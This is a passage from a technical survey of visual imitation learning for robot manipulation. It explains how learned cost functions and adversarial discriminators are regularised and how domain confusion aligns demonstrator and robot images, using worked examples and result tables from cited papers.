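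Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Visual Imitation Learning with Inverse Dynamics Representations*, use actions more simply, by training a network to predict which action the robot took between two successive images. A car in the background doesn't help predict the action, so the features can leave it out. The critic's loss also shapes these features. The reward combines a discriminator with a measure of how closely a whole trajectory matches a demonstrated one.

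Li and colleagues recorded demonstrations in clean scenes and trained the learner in scenes with new backgrounds, white noise or random masks. In clean scenes, nearly all methods performed alike. Under the disturbances, PatchAIL's score dropped sharply, while the method using inverse-dynamics features came close to expert performance with noise and masks. New backgrounds remained hard for every method. SeMAIL did no better than the other older methods, and Li and colleagues attributed this to the effort of training its model. Its demonstrations also had no moving background to learn from. Each curve averages only three runs. Removing the inverse-dynamics objective alone lowered the final performance, more so on the harder of two tasks.

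In the almond-pouring task, the receiving cup stands still whatever the arm does, so SeMAIL would tend to classify it as background, along with the lamp. The cup's position does not help to infer the last action either. A teacher's hand on the gripper, however, moves exactly as the gripper does. Splitting the image by what the actions influence could therefore keep the hand and discard the cup, although pouring requires the opposite. In Li and colleagues' method, the critic's loss might restore the cup, because future reward depends on it. SeMAIL's discriminator has no such signal. Most of SeMAIL's test tasks involved a body that has to move in a certain way, so nearly everything that matters is part of the body. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that something their method treats as a distraction can become relevant to the task.

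### What a person still has to decide

Each of these inputs depends on someone's judgement of what matters, more obviously in some cases than in others. Das and colleagues trained their keypoint detector on 108 short clips in which the arm held an object and turned only its last joint, so that the detector would place its keypoints on the object rather than the arm. They also needed demonstrations filmed from the robot's point of view. Sermanet and colleagues cropped the robot's images to the door and chose the number of stages. The spatial autoencoder needs a picture of the finished task to prune its points.

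The later methods replace such choices with a general rule, and someone has to know whether the rule suits the task. Giammarino and colleagues assume that expert and learner share one environment. Li and colleagues warn that their features may fail if actions have different effects in the expert's and learner's environments. Kinesthetic teaching comes close to that case, because the person's push moves the arm and the motor commands alone do not explain the motion. SeMAIL assumes that the relevant parts of an image are those the robot can influence. It also has a setting for how strongly to push content into the background, and Wan and colleagues varied it between 0.25 and 2 across tasks. In simulation, researchers can use a true score to find which value works. A team that is learning a cost because it has no such score would have to check that the reconstructions still show the cup.

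Pretrained encoders might reduce this work, but Wan and colleagues leave combining one with SeMAIL to future research. They expect aligning the two sets of behaviour to matter more than describing the images well. As evidence, they cite a method that used random image changes without alignment and failed on their tasks. This evidence is indirect, because randomly changing images differs from using features learned from a million photographs.

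## Regularising the cost network

The inputs determine which cost functions a network can express. Many of these functions fit the demonstrations equally well, and a regulariser favours some over others, usually through a penalty added to the training loss. Every penalty reflects an assumption about what a good cost function looks like, and an assumption that suits joint angles can be wrong for images.

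### Penalties on how the cost changes over time

Earlier methods penalised the size of the cost's weights. Finn and colleagues thought this often too weak for neural networks, because two weights of the same size can have very different effects on the cost. In guided cost learning they penalised the course of the cost along a trajectory instead, with two terms:

$$g_{\text{lcr}}(\tau)=\sum_t\big[(c_{t+1}-c_t)-(c_t-c_{t-1})\big]^2 \qquad g_{\text{mono}}(\tau)=\sum_t\big[\max(0,\;c_t-c_{t-1}-1)\big]^2$$

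Here $c_t$ is the cost at time $t$. The term $g_{\text{lcr}}$ (for "local constant rate") applies to both demonstrations and samples, and it is small when the cost changes by about the same amount at every step. Rapid fluctuation in the cost is often a sign of overfitting and makes the cost harder for a new policy to optimise. The hinge term $g_{\text{mono}}$ applies only to demonstrations. It suits tasks whose goal is to reach a final condition, where a demonstration should make steady progress.

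A trajectory with costs 10, 8, 9 and 5 has changes of −2, +1 and −4. The differences between successive changes are 3 and −5, so $g_{\text{lcr}}$ is $9+25=34$. A steady fall from 10 to 8, 6 and 4 would give 0. The hinge subtracts 1 from each change, leaving −3, 0 and −5. None of these is positive, so the penalty is 0, even though the cost rose from 8 to 9.

That is odd, because Finn and colleagues write that the hinge should make the cost fall strictly at every step. As printed, it gives no penalty when the cost rises by up to 1 per step, so the cost could rise by 99 over a pour of 100 steps without penalty. With $+1$ in place of $-1$, it would penalise any step where the cost fell by less than 1, and the penalty in the example would be 4. The minus sign is probably a slip, but the formula alone doesn't show which version the experiments used.

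In an appendix, Finn and colleagues removed each term in turn on two simulated tasks, arm reaching and peg insertion, with four task settings in total. The second-difference penalty clearly improved the results in all four, and without it the arm never inserted the peg. The hinge helped in three of the four. They also initialised the cost network as the identity function, so that training began from a simple cost, and found that this improved generalisation. All of these networks took positions and velocities as input.

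With images, the same penalties can favour the wrong feature. A teacher's hand that is in view throughout adds the same amount to the cost of every frame, so it contributes nothing to the second differences. If the cost instead counts almonds on the table, and one falls onto it, the cost goes 0, 0, 1, 1. The second differences are then 1 and −1, and the penalty is 2. The penalty therefore discourages the network from using the spill but not from using the hand. A strict hinge would penalise a cost that stays flat, but a cost that only tracked elapsed time would satisfy it.

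### Random changes to the images

Image augmentation works on the training data and leaves the loss alone. Before each update, the program alters every image $x$ with a randomly drawn transformation $T$ and keeps its label $y$, so the network minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_T\big[\ell(D(T(x)),\,y)\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the classification loss. This builds in the assumption that $T$ changes nothing that should affect the score.

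Suppose a new lamp makes every demonstration frame 10 grey levels brighter than every robot frame. If training shifts the brightness of each image by a random amount between −30 and +30, each group covers 60 levels and shares 50 of them with the other. The best classifier based on brightness alone is right only 58% of the time. It outputs exactly 0.5 at either group's original brightness, so the lamp no longer affects the reward.

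But the designer has to anticipate the difference. Shifting the brightness does not remove a hand from the image, and a scratched gripper stays darker than the table beside it. A transformation can also destroy information the task needs. Flipping the image left to right is harmless if the robot has to lift a banana, but not if it has to put a plate in the third slot from the left.

In Xu and Denil's experiments, augmentation could determine whether a robot learned at all. They used much the same image changes as the TRAIL experiments, with flips instead of rotations, along with dropout (which switches off random parts of a network during training) in the last layers. In simulated lifting, a discriminator without these measures overfitted from the start and the robot learned nothing. With them, the standard adversarial method made progress, but in the harder stacking task it still began to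 overfit after 10 million steps. A simulated walker learned almost perfectly with or without regularisation, so success on such a benchmark is little evidence that a method will work for manipulation.

### Limits on how steep the network can be

Instead of hiding particular differences, one can stop the discriminator from reacting strongly to any small difference. A gradient penalty does this by adding a term to the loss:

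$$\lambda\big(\lVert\nabla_{\hat x}f(\hat x)\rVert-k\big)^2,\qquad \hat x=\epsilon x_{\text{demo}}+(1-\epsilon)x_{\text{robot}}$$

Here $f$ is the logit, the discriminator's output before it becomes a probability, and $\hat x$ is a random blend of a demonstration and a robot sample. The gradient measures how fast the output changes with the input. Training pushes the gradient's length towards a target $k$, usually 0 or 1, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly.

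Spectral normalisation puts a hard limit on how much the network's output can change when its input changes. It divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. With ordinary activation functions, the network then satisfies $|f(x_2)-f(x_1)|\le\lVert x_2-x_1\rVert$.

Both methods depend on how one measures the distance between two inputs. For images, they normally use the distance between pixel values, which has little to do with how much the difference matters. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers, here scaled from 0 to 1. If a lamp brightens the scene and raises every number by 0.04, which is barely visible, the image moves by $0.04\sqrt{12288}\approx4.4$. If a spilled almond covers four pixels and changes their 12 numbers by 0.5, the image moves by $0.5\sqrt{12}\approx1.7$. Under spectral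 normalisation, the logit can therefore change by up to 4.4 for the lamp but only up to 1.7 for the almond.

Orsini and colleagues ran the largest comparison of such methods, using state vectors as input. Spectral normalisation did best overall. Gradient penalties, dropout and weight decay (which shrinks all weights towards zero) were about equal and only slightly worse. They were surprised that dropout and weight decay did so well, because they had not seen either used in adversarial imitation before. Hardly any regulariser made a difference on the four easiest tasks, but several helped on the simulated humanoid and the five-fingered hand.

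The regularisation that worked best was far stronger than usual. Dropout did best when it removed 50% of the inputs and 75% of the hidden units. Removing half the inputs would hide a single telltale pixel half the time, but not a hand that covers several hundred pixels. The best weight decay coefficient was 10, much larger than is typical in supervised learning. Without a regulariser inside the network, the best learning rate for the discriminator was $10^{-6}$, at least a hundred times lower than the policy's. This low rate was probably acting as a regulariser, because a network that learns so slowly has less chance to memorise.

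The choice of regulariser can affect which of two imitation methods performs better. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) compares a new formula for turning the discriminator's output into a reward with the standard one, using each of four regularisers and no regulariser. The new formula performed better in three of the five cases.

### A limit on information

Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, limited how much the discriminator can learn about each input. An encoder first turns the input $x$ into a random code $z$, drawn from a distribution $e(z|x)$, and the discriminator sees only the code. The constraint applies to the mutual information between $x$ and $z$, which measures how much the code reveals about the input:

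$$I(X,Z)=\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big[e(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big]$$

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, and $p(z)$ is the overall distribution of codes. Computing $p(z)$ would require an average over all inputs, so Peng and colleagues replaced it with a fixed bell curve $r(z)$. The replacement can only overestimate the information:

$$I(X,Z)=\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big[e(z|x)\,\|\,r(z)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big[p(z)\,\|\,r(z)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big[e(z|x)\,\|\,r(z)\big]$$

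Keeping the right-hand side below a limit $I_c$ therefore keeps the true information below it too. A multiplier $\beta$ turns the constraint into a penalty:

$$\min_{D,e}\;\max_{\beta\ge0}\;\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}(D,e)+\beta\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big[e(z|x)\,\|\,r(z)\big]-I_c\Big)$$

The program raises $\beta$ when the code carries more information than the limit allows and lowers it when the code carries less. This adjustment mattered in the paper's tests, where a small fixed $\beta$ gave the same results as no bottleneck, and a large one sped up early learning but led to a worse final policy.

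A discriminator needs one bit of information per input, or 0.693 nats (the units used in these formulas), to tell demonstrations from samples without error. Peng and colleagues set $I_c$ to 0.5, so the discriminator could never be perfect and the policy always had room to improve. By Fano's inequality, which relates information to the lowest possible error rate, 0.5 nats still allow an accuracy of up to about 95%.

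The bottleneck assumes that the most compact way to recognise a demonstration is also the relevant one. Suppose the code is a single number with random noise of standard deviation 1, centred on $+1$ when a hand is in view and on $-1$ when it isn't. Its divergence from a standard bell curve is $1^2/2=0.5$, which uses the entire budget. The code identifies demonstrations 84% of the time, but none of the budget is left for encoding the almonds. The reward is affected at least as much, because Peng and colleagues computed it from the centre of the code, without the noise.

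The bottleneck worked well where the two sets of images matched. With it, a simulated humanoid learned to run from a video of 64-by-64 colour frames, but it failed with the standard adversarial method and with a reward based on pixel differences. The discriminator with a bottleneck responded mostly to patches around the runner. The scenes were synthetic, and Peng and colleagues left real videos to future work. When the input was recorded human motions instead of pixels, the bottleneck reduced the average joint error on a dance from 1.31 radians to 0.40, and adding a gradient penalty reduced it to 0.15.

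They also tested whether a learned reward could train a new policy, which the 2016 pouring cost did badly. They learned a reward in one maze, froze it, and used it to train a new policy in the maze's mirror image. The table gives average scores over five runs, where higher is better.

| Reward learned with | Simple maze | Maze with two inner walls |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning | −15.3 | −0.2 |
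| The same with a gradient penalty | −9.1 | −0.1 |
| Random code, no limit on information | −25.5 | 62.3 |
| Bottleneck | −10.0 | 74.0 |
| Bottleneck and gradient penalty | −9.2 | 156.5 |
| Expert | −5.1 | 153.2 |

In the harder maze, most of the improvement over the standard method appeared without any limit on information. The score was 62.3 without the limit and 74.0 with it, but both standard deviations were above 30, so the limit may have added nothing until it was combined with a gradient penalty. The inputs were positions in the maze, so the expert's inputs differed from the learner's only in where each one went.

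### Treating the robot's attempts as unlabelled

The positive-unlabelled method of Xu and Denil, which counts a share $\eta$ of the robot's frames as successes, starts from this mixture:

$$p_{\text{robot}}=\eta\,p_{\text{success}}+(1-\eta)\,p_{\text{failure}}$$

As before, $R_0$ is the average loss from labelling a set of frames "failure". Averaging it over both sides and rearranging gives

$$(1-\eta)\,R_0(\text{failures})=R_0(\text{robot})-\eta\,R_0(\text{successes})$$

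Nobody has sorted the robot's successes from its failures, so the method uses the demonstrations in their place. The discriminator then minimises

$$\eta\,R_1(\text{demos})+\max\big(-\beta,\;R_0(\text{robot})-\eta\,R_0(\text{demos})\big)$$

where $R_1$ is the average loss from labelling frames "success" and $\beta$ is now a small tolerance. (When Xu and Denil write this out in logarithms, they swap the robot's frames and the demonstrations inside the maximum. The derivation by Żołna and colleagues in 2020 has them in the order shown here.)

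Suppose $\eta=0.5$ and the discriminator outputs 0.99 for every demonstration and 0.01 for every robot frame. Labelling the robot's frames as failures gives a loss of 0.01, and labelling the demonstrations as failures gives 4.61. The estimate is therefore $0.01-0.5\times4.61\approx-2.29$, and the method reverses the gradient step. If the discriminator instead outputs 0.99 for half of the robot's frames, the estimate is about 0, which satisfies the objective.

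The method assumes a value for $\eta$, and the right value changes as the robot improves. In simulated lifting, the discriminator rejected nearly everything when $\eta$ was low and accepted nearly everything when it was high. At 0.5, it correctly classified both held-out demonstrations and held-out failures. Xu and Denil found that value by trial and expect it to differ between tasks. The method also assumes that the demonstrations look like the robot's own successes, which is false when a hand appears in every demonstration and in none of the robot's frames. A discriminator can then satisfy the objective by accepting the demonstrations and any half of the robot's frames, such as the brighter half.

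In the comparison by Orsini and colleagues, this loss was mediocre on most tasks but the best choice on the two with human demonstrations. On the tasks with the five-fingered hand, the loss did much better without the lower bound of $-\beta$, which Xu and Denil had added to prevent overfitting. Orsini and colleagues used small networks that took states as input, and these may have overfitted too little to need a bound meant for large image networks.

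### Discriminators in 2026

Recent robot systems mostly combine several mild regularisers. *TAD* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) used a discriminator to improve a vision-language-action model, a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction. The discriminator compared the policy's behaviour with recordings of a stronger policy and took only eight joint positions as input. It was trained with weight decay, label smoothing, and a short replay that mixed in samples from the last four batches to keep it from fitting only the newest one.

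Label smoothing replaces the targets 1 and 0 with 0.9 and 0.1. Even if a telltale feature separates the two groups perfectly, the best outputs are then 0.9 and 0.1, which keeps the logit between about −2.2 and 2.2 and stops the reward from growing without limit. Label smoothing does not make the network learn other features, because once the output equals the target for every frame, the gradient on those features is zero.

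The short replay goes against the advice of Orsini and colleagues, who found that the discriminator should draw on as many of the learner's past attempts as possible. Zhu and Wang did not vary the replay length on its own, so their results are not evidence against that advice.

Zhu and Wang's failed versions are more informative. The policy started with a success rate of 26.2% on a simulated pick-and-place task. An early discriminator, which also received the actions, reached an accuracy of 0.998 and left the success rate at 25.4%. Weaker training and label smoothing lowered the accuracy to between 0.7 and 0.8, but the success rate stayed at about 26%. The full set of regularisers did no better. Success rose to 68.8% only when they raised the policy's learning rate 25-fold, with the same discriminator recipe. A gradient penalty added later gave no clear gain, but making four passes over each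 batch of the policy's data instead of one raised success to 76.6%. Lowering the discriminator's accuracy had not been enough because the policy was learning too slowly to use the reward.

Researchers working on legged robots still often complain of saturation. According to *PDM* (2026), discriminators become overconfident early in training, and artefacts from transferring human motion to a robot's body make this worse. The policy's rewards can then become so small that noise hides the differences between them, and settings that prevent this on one task may not work on another. To counter saturation, *KlaskTron-IL* froze the discriminator whenever its accuracy rose too high. Even so, the discriminator may have separated experts from the learner only by the size of their actions.

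Gains elsewhere are modest. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) reports that an extra regularisation term for the discriminator raised final scores on four simulated locomotion tasks by three to six points, for example from 66.8 to 71.4 on the four-legged Ant.

### What a general penalty cannot know

The smoothness penalties contain no information about the task, so each applies the same limit to the lamp and the almonds. This supports the warning from the TRAIL experiments that strong regularisation can make matters worse when the spurious feature is simpler than the task. In a laboratory, the lighting or a person's hand is usually simpler to detect than the angle of a cup.

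The same problem affects policies that copy actions. In *Inner Product Regularization for Imitation Learning*, Christie, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue that a policy should ignore background clutter but still respond when its target moves, and that penalties on the size of the gradient weaken both responses. In their simulated tests, such penalties often did worse than plain behavioural cloning.

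Their alternative penalises a policy for ignoring different input changes in similar states. At each state $s$, they compute the matrix $J(s)^{\mathsf T}J(s)$, where $J$ holds the rates at which each action changes with each input. Input changes that this matrix maps to zero have no immediate effect on the policy. They average the matrices over groups of similar states and penalise the smallest eigenvalues of the average, which are zero only if the policy ignores the same changes throughout the group. In three tasks on a real robot arm, this raised the average success rate from 18% to 57% without extra data.

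Christie and colleagues tested the penalty on policies that take object positions as input. It would probably help less with a cost that detects a hand. A cost has a single output, so it responds to only one direction of change at each state. If that direction is "more hand" at every state, the response is perfectly consistent and the penalty is zero.

### Penalising relations that change between settings

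To separate a spurious feature from a needed one, a penalty needs some evidence about which is which. Causal invariance takes that evidence from differences between settings, such as different teachers, rooms or days. If a feature belongs to the task, its relation to the label should be the same in all of them. Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023), in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, applied this idea to the discriminator. For each setting $e$ they added a penalty to its classification loss $\mathcal{L}^e$:

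$$\mathcal{L}^e(f)+\lambda\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial w}\,\mathcal{L}^e(w f)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^2$$

The logit is multiplied by a dummy factor $w$ that always equals 1. The derivative with respect to $w$ shows whether the discriminator would do better in that setting if it were more confident or less confident. If it should be more confident in one setting and less confident in another, then it relies on something whose meaning changes between them.

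In an example with two teachers, the first usually has a sleeve in the picture. The network can base its logit on either of two features, each of which predicts, yes or no, whether a frame comes from a demonstration.

| Feature | Guesses right, first teacher | Guesses right, second teacher | Average loss | Derivative, first teacher | Derivative, second teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper over the cup | 80% | 80% | 0.500 | 0 | 0 |
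| Sleeve in view | 95% | 70% | 0.464 | −0.19 | +0.19 |

Ordinary training leads the network to rely on the sleeve, because this gives a lower loss than relying on the gripper. The invariance penalty adds $0.19^2\lambda$ per teacher if the network relies on the sleeve and nothing if it relies on the gripper. With $\lambda=50$, the value used in the experiments below, relying on the gripper gives the lower total loss.

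The method depends on keeping the settings separate. If the program pools both teachers' data and computes one derivative, −0.19 and +0.19 cancel, and the network isn't penalised for relying on the sleeve. Ovinnikov and Buhmann write that the settings don't need explicit labels. They assume the data come from different settings anyway, either because several experts supplied demonstrations or because the learner's stored attempts come from many successive policies. In the second case, the penalty may work partly by simply limiting overconfidence.

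They tested it on simulated bodies, using ten expert trajectories for each. An off-policy learner reuses stored attempts by earlier policies, while an on-policy learner uses only its newest attempts.

| Body and learner | No regulariser | Gradient penalty | Invariance penalty | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, off-policy | 2163 | 3292 | 4291 | 4304 |
| HalfCheetah, off-policy | 942 | 1983 | 2353 | 9019 |
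| Ant, on-policy | 18 | −28 | 26 | 4304 |
| HalfCheetah, on-policy | 2577 | 4118 | 2788 | 9019 |

The most impressive result is for Ant with the off-policy learner, though the standard deviations there range from 1,243 to 1,835. With the on-policy learner, the gradient penalty was clearly better on HalfCheetah, but nothing worked on Ant.

In another experiment, ten experts walked to a goal in the plane, each deliberately routed through a different intermediate point, so there was a known spurious feature to remove. Ovinnikov and Buhmann tried four strengths of the penalty with two imitation methods and four training schedules. Only 16 of the 32 combinations beat the corresponding run without a penalty, although they describe its effect as consistently positive. They used only states as inputs in both experiments and left images to future work.

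Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, applied the idea to rewards and divided the data explicitly by source. They explain that when several experts with different habits get the same label, the learned reward includes those habits as if they were part of the task. Policies trained on the regularised reward did better when the environment's dynamics changed. They also distinguish the penalty from worst-case training, which can concentrate on whichever expert is hardest to fit, even if that expert's habits are spurious.

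When the cost is learned from images, this penalty depends on how the recordings vary. Sleeves and daylight differ between teachers and days, so a team that notes who recorded each demonstration and when can penalise reliance on them. The penalty does not apply to a hand that appears in every demonstration and in none of the robot's attempts, because its relation to the label is the same in every setting. If some demonstrations were recorded by remote control, with no hand in view, the hand would identify the other demonstrations perfectly but these no better than chance, and the penalty would apply. A team that can record demonstrations by remote control might prefer to use only those.

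## Making demonstrator and robot images comparable

General penalties don't distinguish irrelevant details in an image, such as a teacher's hand, from relevant ones, such as the tilt of a cup. Domain confusion uses the known source of each image, demonstration or robot, to train features that look the same for both. Finn and colleagues proposed it in 2016 after their attempt to learn a cost function from pixels failed, and other groups have since built and tested it.

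### Domain confusion

The method comes from computer vision, where a typical problem is recognising objects in photographs from a new camera when only photographs from an old camera are labelled. Each camera's pictures form a visual domain, a set of images that share characteristics such as viewpoint, lighting and background. A network trained on the old pictures may rely on details that the new ones lack.

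*Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015) describes a network with three parts. A feature extractor turns each image into a list of numbers. A label predictor uses these numbers to identify the object, and a domain classifier uses them to predict which camera took the picture. The domain classifier learns to predict correctly, while the extractor learns to make it fail. If no classifier can exceed 50% accuracy, the features have the same distribution for both cameras, so the label predictor cannot rely on camera-specific details.

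Ganin and Lempitsky fitted both goals into ordinary gradient descent with a gradient reversal layer, introduced in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014). The layer sits between the extractor and the domain classifier. On the way forward it passes the features on unchanged. On the way back it multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$, so the extractor's weights $\theta_F$ move in the direction that makes the domain classifier worse:

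$$\theta_F \leftarrow \theta_F-\eta\left(\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{label}}}{\partial\theta_F}-\lambda\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{domain}}}{\partial\theta_F}\right)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. Suppose one weight controls how strongly the features respond to a sleeve. Its gradient is 0 from the label loss and −0.3 from the domain loss, so a larger weight would help the domain classifier. With $\lambda=0.5$ the combined gradient is +0.15, so the step shrinks the weight. Another weight controls the response to the cup's tilt, with gradients of −0.4 from the label loss and −0.2 from the domain loss. These combine to −0.3, so the response to tilt grows. With $\lambda=3$ they would combine to +0.2, and training would suppress the response to tilt as well as to the sleeve.

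### Third-person imitation

*Third-Person Imitation Learning* (Stadie, Abbeel and Sutskever, 2017) applied this to adversarial imitation. "Third-person" means the learner watches someone else do the task from another viewpoint. Here the label is whether the behaviour comes from an expert, and training works as follows.

1. Film an expert doing the task in the demonstrator's domain, and film a non-expert failing at it in the same domain. Also film the learner's current attempts.
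2. Pass two frames, four time steps apart, through the same feature extractor.
3. Let the expert classifier use both sets of features to guess whether the behaviour is an expert's.
4. Let the domain classifier use the first frame's features to guess whose domain it is, with a gradient reversal layer in between.
5. Update all three networks on the sum of the expert loss and $\lambda$ times the domain loss.
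6. Reward the learner with the expert classifier's probability that its behaviour is an expert's, update the policy, and repeat.

The second frame is there because a single image may not show whether the behaviour is good. A robot far from its target could be moving badly or could have had an unlucky start. *Active Third-Person Imitation Learning* (Klein, Singla and Weinberger, 2023) gives a clearer example from earlier work, in which the task is to run clockwise around a circle. A runner going the other way passes through the same positions, so no reward computed from single frames of position can distinguish the two directions.

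Stadie and colleagues used three simulated tasks. In the first, a point moves to a target in a plane, and in the second, an arm with two joints reaches for a target. In both, the demonstrator's and robot's camera angles differed by about 40 degrees, and the target changed colour. In the arm task, the arm's length also changed, and the new camera angle turned the background from mostly grey to about 30% black. In the third task, balancing a pendulum, only the pendulum's colour changed.

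The learner found reasonable policies for all three tasks, although training was unstable at first. Domain confusion was essential for good results on every task, while the second frame helped only slightly. On the point task, the final reward fell roughly linearly as the angle between the cameras grew. On the reaching task, the reward varied more erratically with the angle.

Some loss may be unavoidable when the camera moves, because a view may not show everything that matters. Klein and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to chop vegetables, where a side view shows how the knife moves and a front view shows where the fingers go. They prove that a learner can match the expert's reward by matching the expert's average features in every view, if the views together determine all the features. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the features and that each view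 shows a linear mixture of them. If the reward is non-linear, a learner can match every view perfectly and still get much less reward than the expert.

The results also depended on $\lambda$. When it was too low, learning was slower and the features still revealed the domain. When it was too high, training destroyed information too quickly for the method to recover an accurate cost. The method failed on the pendulum when the camera angle changed. Stadie and colleagues explain that the scene has no target point, so features that were the same in both views contained too little information.

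### When "expert" and "demonstrator's domain" are the same label

Domain confusion treats any feature that reveals the domain as a nuisance. This is often reasonable for photographs, since two cameras may capture a similar mix of cats and dogs. In imitation, however, one domain shows an expert and the other shows a beginner, so differences in skill can also reveal the domain.

Suppose the cup is tilted in 90% of the demonstration frames and 20% of the robot's. A classifier that labels a frame "demonstration" whenever the cup is tilted is right for 90% of the demonstration frames and 80% of the robot's, an average accuracy of 85%. If training drives every domain classifier down to 50%, the features must have the same distribution in both domains, and so must anything computed from them. The extractor therefore can't keep a feature that accurately indicates tilt, because tilt is more common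 in the demonstrations.

An extractor that treats tilt the same way in both domains has to drop it completely. One that treats the domains differently could keep a distorted version, for instance by coding some of the robot's level cups as tilted. But any classifier based on these features predicts "tilted" in the same share $p$ of frames in both domains, so its error rate is at least $|0.9-p|$ on the demonstration frames and at least $|p-0.2|$ on the robot's. The two error rates add up to at least 0.7, so they average at least 35%.

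The conflict disappears once the robot also tilts the cup in 90% of its frames, but the robot needs the reward to learn to do that. At the start of training, the "expert" label is tied to the domain even more closely than tilt is. If the demonstrator's domain contains only expert behaviour, "expert" and "demonstrator's domain" mark exactly the same frames, so features that carry no information about one carry none about the other.

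Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, proved a general version of this trade-off. *A Survey of Unsupervised Deep Domain Adaptation* (2018) gives their bound as

$$\varepsilon_S+\varepsilon_T\;\ge\;\tfrac12\big(d_Y-d_Z\big)^2\qquad\text{if } d_Y\ge d_Z$$

where $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_T$ are a classifier's error rates in the two domains. The distances $d_Y$ and $d_Z$ measure how much the domains differ in their label frequencies and in their features. Both are Jensen–Shannon distances, which run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions without overlap, when measured in bits. In the tilt example $d_Y$ is 0.63, so perfectly aligned features ($d_Z=0$) give errors that sum to at least 0.20. The direct count above gives a much stronger limit of 0.7, but the formula also covers partial alignment.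 If the features may differ by 0.3, for example, the minimum falls to about 0.05.

A follow-up, *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020), concludes that methods that align features while minimising error in one domain are "fundamentally flawed" when label frequencies differ between domains.

Equal frequencies don't guarantee success either, as an example by Zhao and colleagues shows. In one domain, the inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those in the upper half have the label 1. In the other, they are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those in the lower half have the label 1. Adding 1 to the first set and subtracting 1 from the second puts both between 0 and 1, where they match perfectly. But the label 1 now belongs to the upper half in one domain and the lower half in the other, so any rule that is right in one is wrong in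 the other. The equivalent for the robot would be features that match the demonstrator's tilted cups with the robot's level ones.

### Choosing which images to compare

The failed attempts in the 2017 method reduce this conflict. They give the expert classifier both good and bad behaviour from the same domain, where the camera angle cannot separate the two. They also make the contents of the two domains more similar. If the cup is tilted in 90% of expert frames and 20% of failure frames, and each kind makes up half of the demonstrator's frames, the overall share is 55%. Tilt then identifies the domain only 67.5% of the time when the robot tilts the cup in 20% of its frames. The accuracy falls to chance when the robot reaches 55% and rises back to 67.5% when it reaches 90%. The pressure to remove tilt therefore weakens as the robot approaches 55% and returns as it moves beyond that.

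A cleaner comparison would leave out the demonstrations and match only behaviour that is equally bad in both domains. *Domain-Robust Visual Imitation Learning with Mutual Information Constraints* (Cetin and Celiktutan, 2021) does this with recordings of random motion in each domain. Its method, DisentanGAIL, requires the features of these recordings to contain almost no information about the domain (at most 0.001 in the paper's setting). TRAIL's constraining sets are based on a similar idea and also contain no task behaviour.

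For the demonstrations and the robot's attempts, they set a much looser limit of 0.99 bits. A yes-or-no label contains at most one bit, so the features can't identify the domain perfectly, and the discriminator benefits from also using progress on the task. The program applies the penalty even below the limit, and reduces its weight only when the estimated information falls under half the limit. Without this, the limit would seem too weak to matter, since 0.99 bits still allow an accuracy of 99.9%.

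The experiments support the argument against complete removal. Lowering the limit from 0.99 to 0.01 reduced the score from 0.89 to 0.65 on an arm-reaching task with changed camera angles, and from 0.89 to 0.59 on pendulum tasks with changed colours. On this scale, 0 is random behaviour and 1 is the expert. Limits between 0.25 and 0.99 gave similar results when only the appearance changed.

The next table compares several versions on the reaching task and on two harder tasks, pushing an object and striking a ball. In those two, both the appearance and the arm differed between expert and learner.

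| Method | Reaching, new camera angle | Pushing | Striking |
|---|---|---|---|
| DisentanGAIL | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Without the random recordings | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Domain confusion in the same network | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| No alignment | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| The original 2017 method | 0.28 | −0.02 | 0.08 |

The original 2017 method did badly, but much of that was due to components other than domain confusion. With the newer network and learning algorithm, domain confusion scored 0.75 at pushing instead of about zero. It still did worse than DisentanGAIL, and at striking it was barely better than no alignment.

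Liu and Cao (2025), in *State-Conditional Adversarial Learning*, compare only images that show the same physical state. In the pouring example, this means matching tilted cups with tilted cups and level cups with level cups. The 90% and 20% then drop out, because tilt cannot identify the domain within either group, while a sleeve still can. For every state $x$, the features $l$ should satisfy

$$p_{\text{source}}(l\mid x)=p_{\text{target}}(l\mid x)$$

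The domain classifier receives the state along with the features, and a correction accounts for how often each state occurs in each dataset.

Liu and Cao trained a simulated racing car to copy an expert's steering and throttle in one visual environment, then tested it in a second environment where the same track looked different. Their only training data from the second environment were images with known states, with no expert actions and no driving by the learner. The method performed well and stably with as few as 256 of these images. It matched or beat a learner that had full expert supervision in the second environment across dataset sizes.

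They also prove an upper limit on the learner's loss in the new environment, but the limit is often too high to be useful:

$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{target}}\le\mathcal{J}_{\text{source}}+\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,(L+\sigma)}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the largest possible loss, $L$ is the remaining misalignment of the features, and $\sigma$ measures how much the raw images differ, a difference no encoder can change. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.99, the right-hand side exceeds $\alpha$ unless $L+\sigma$ is below about 0.005. More usefully, the losses in both environments are equal when the features are perfectly aligned. In a test with 20 trained drivers, the estimated misalignment correlated strongly with performance on the new track.

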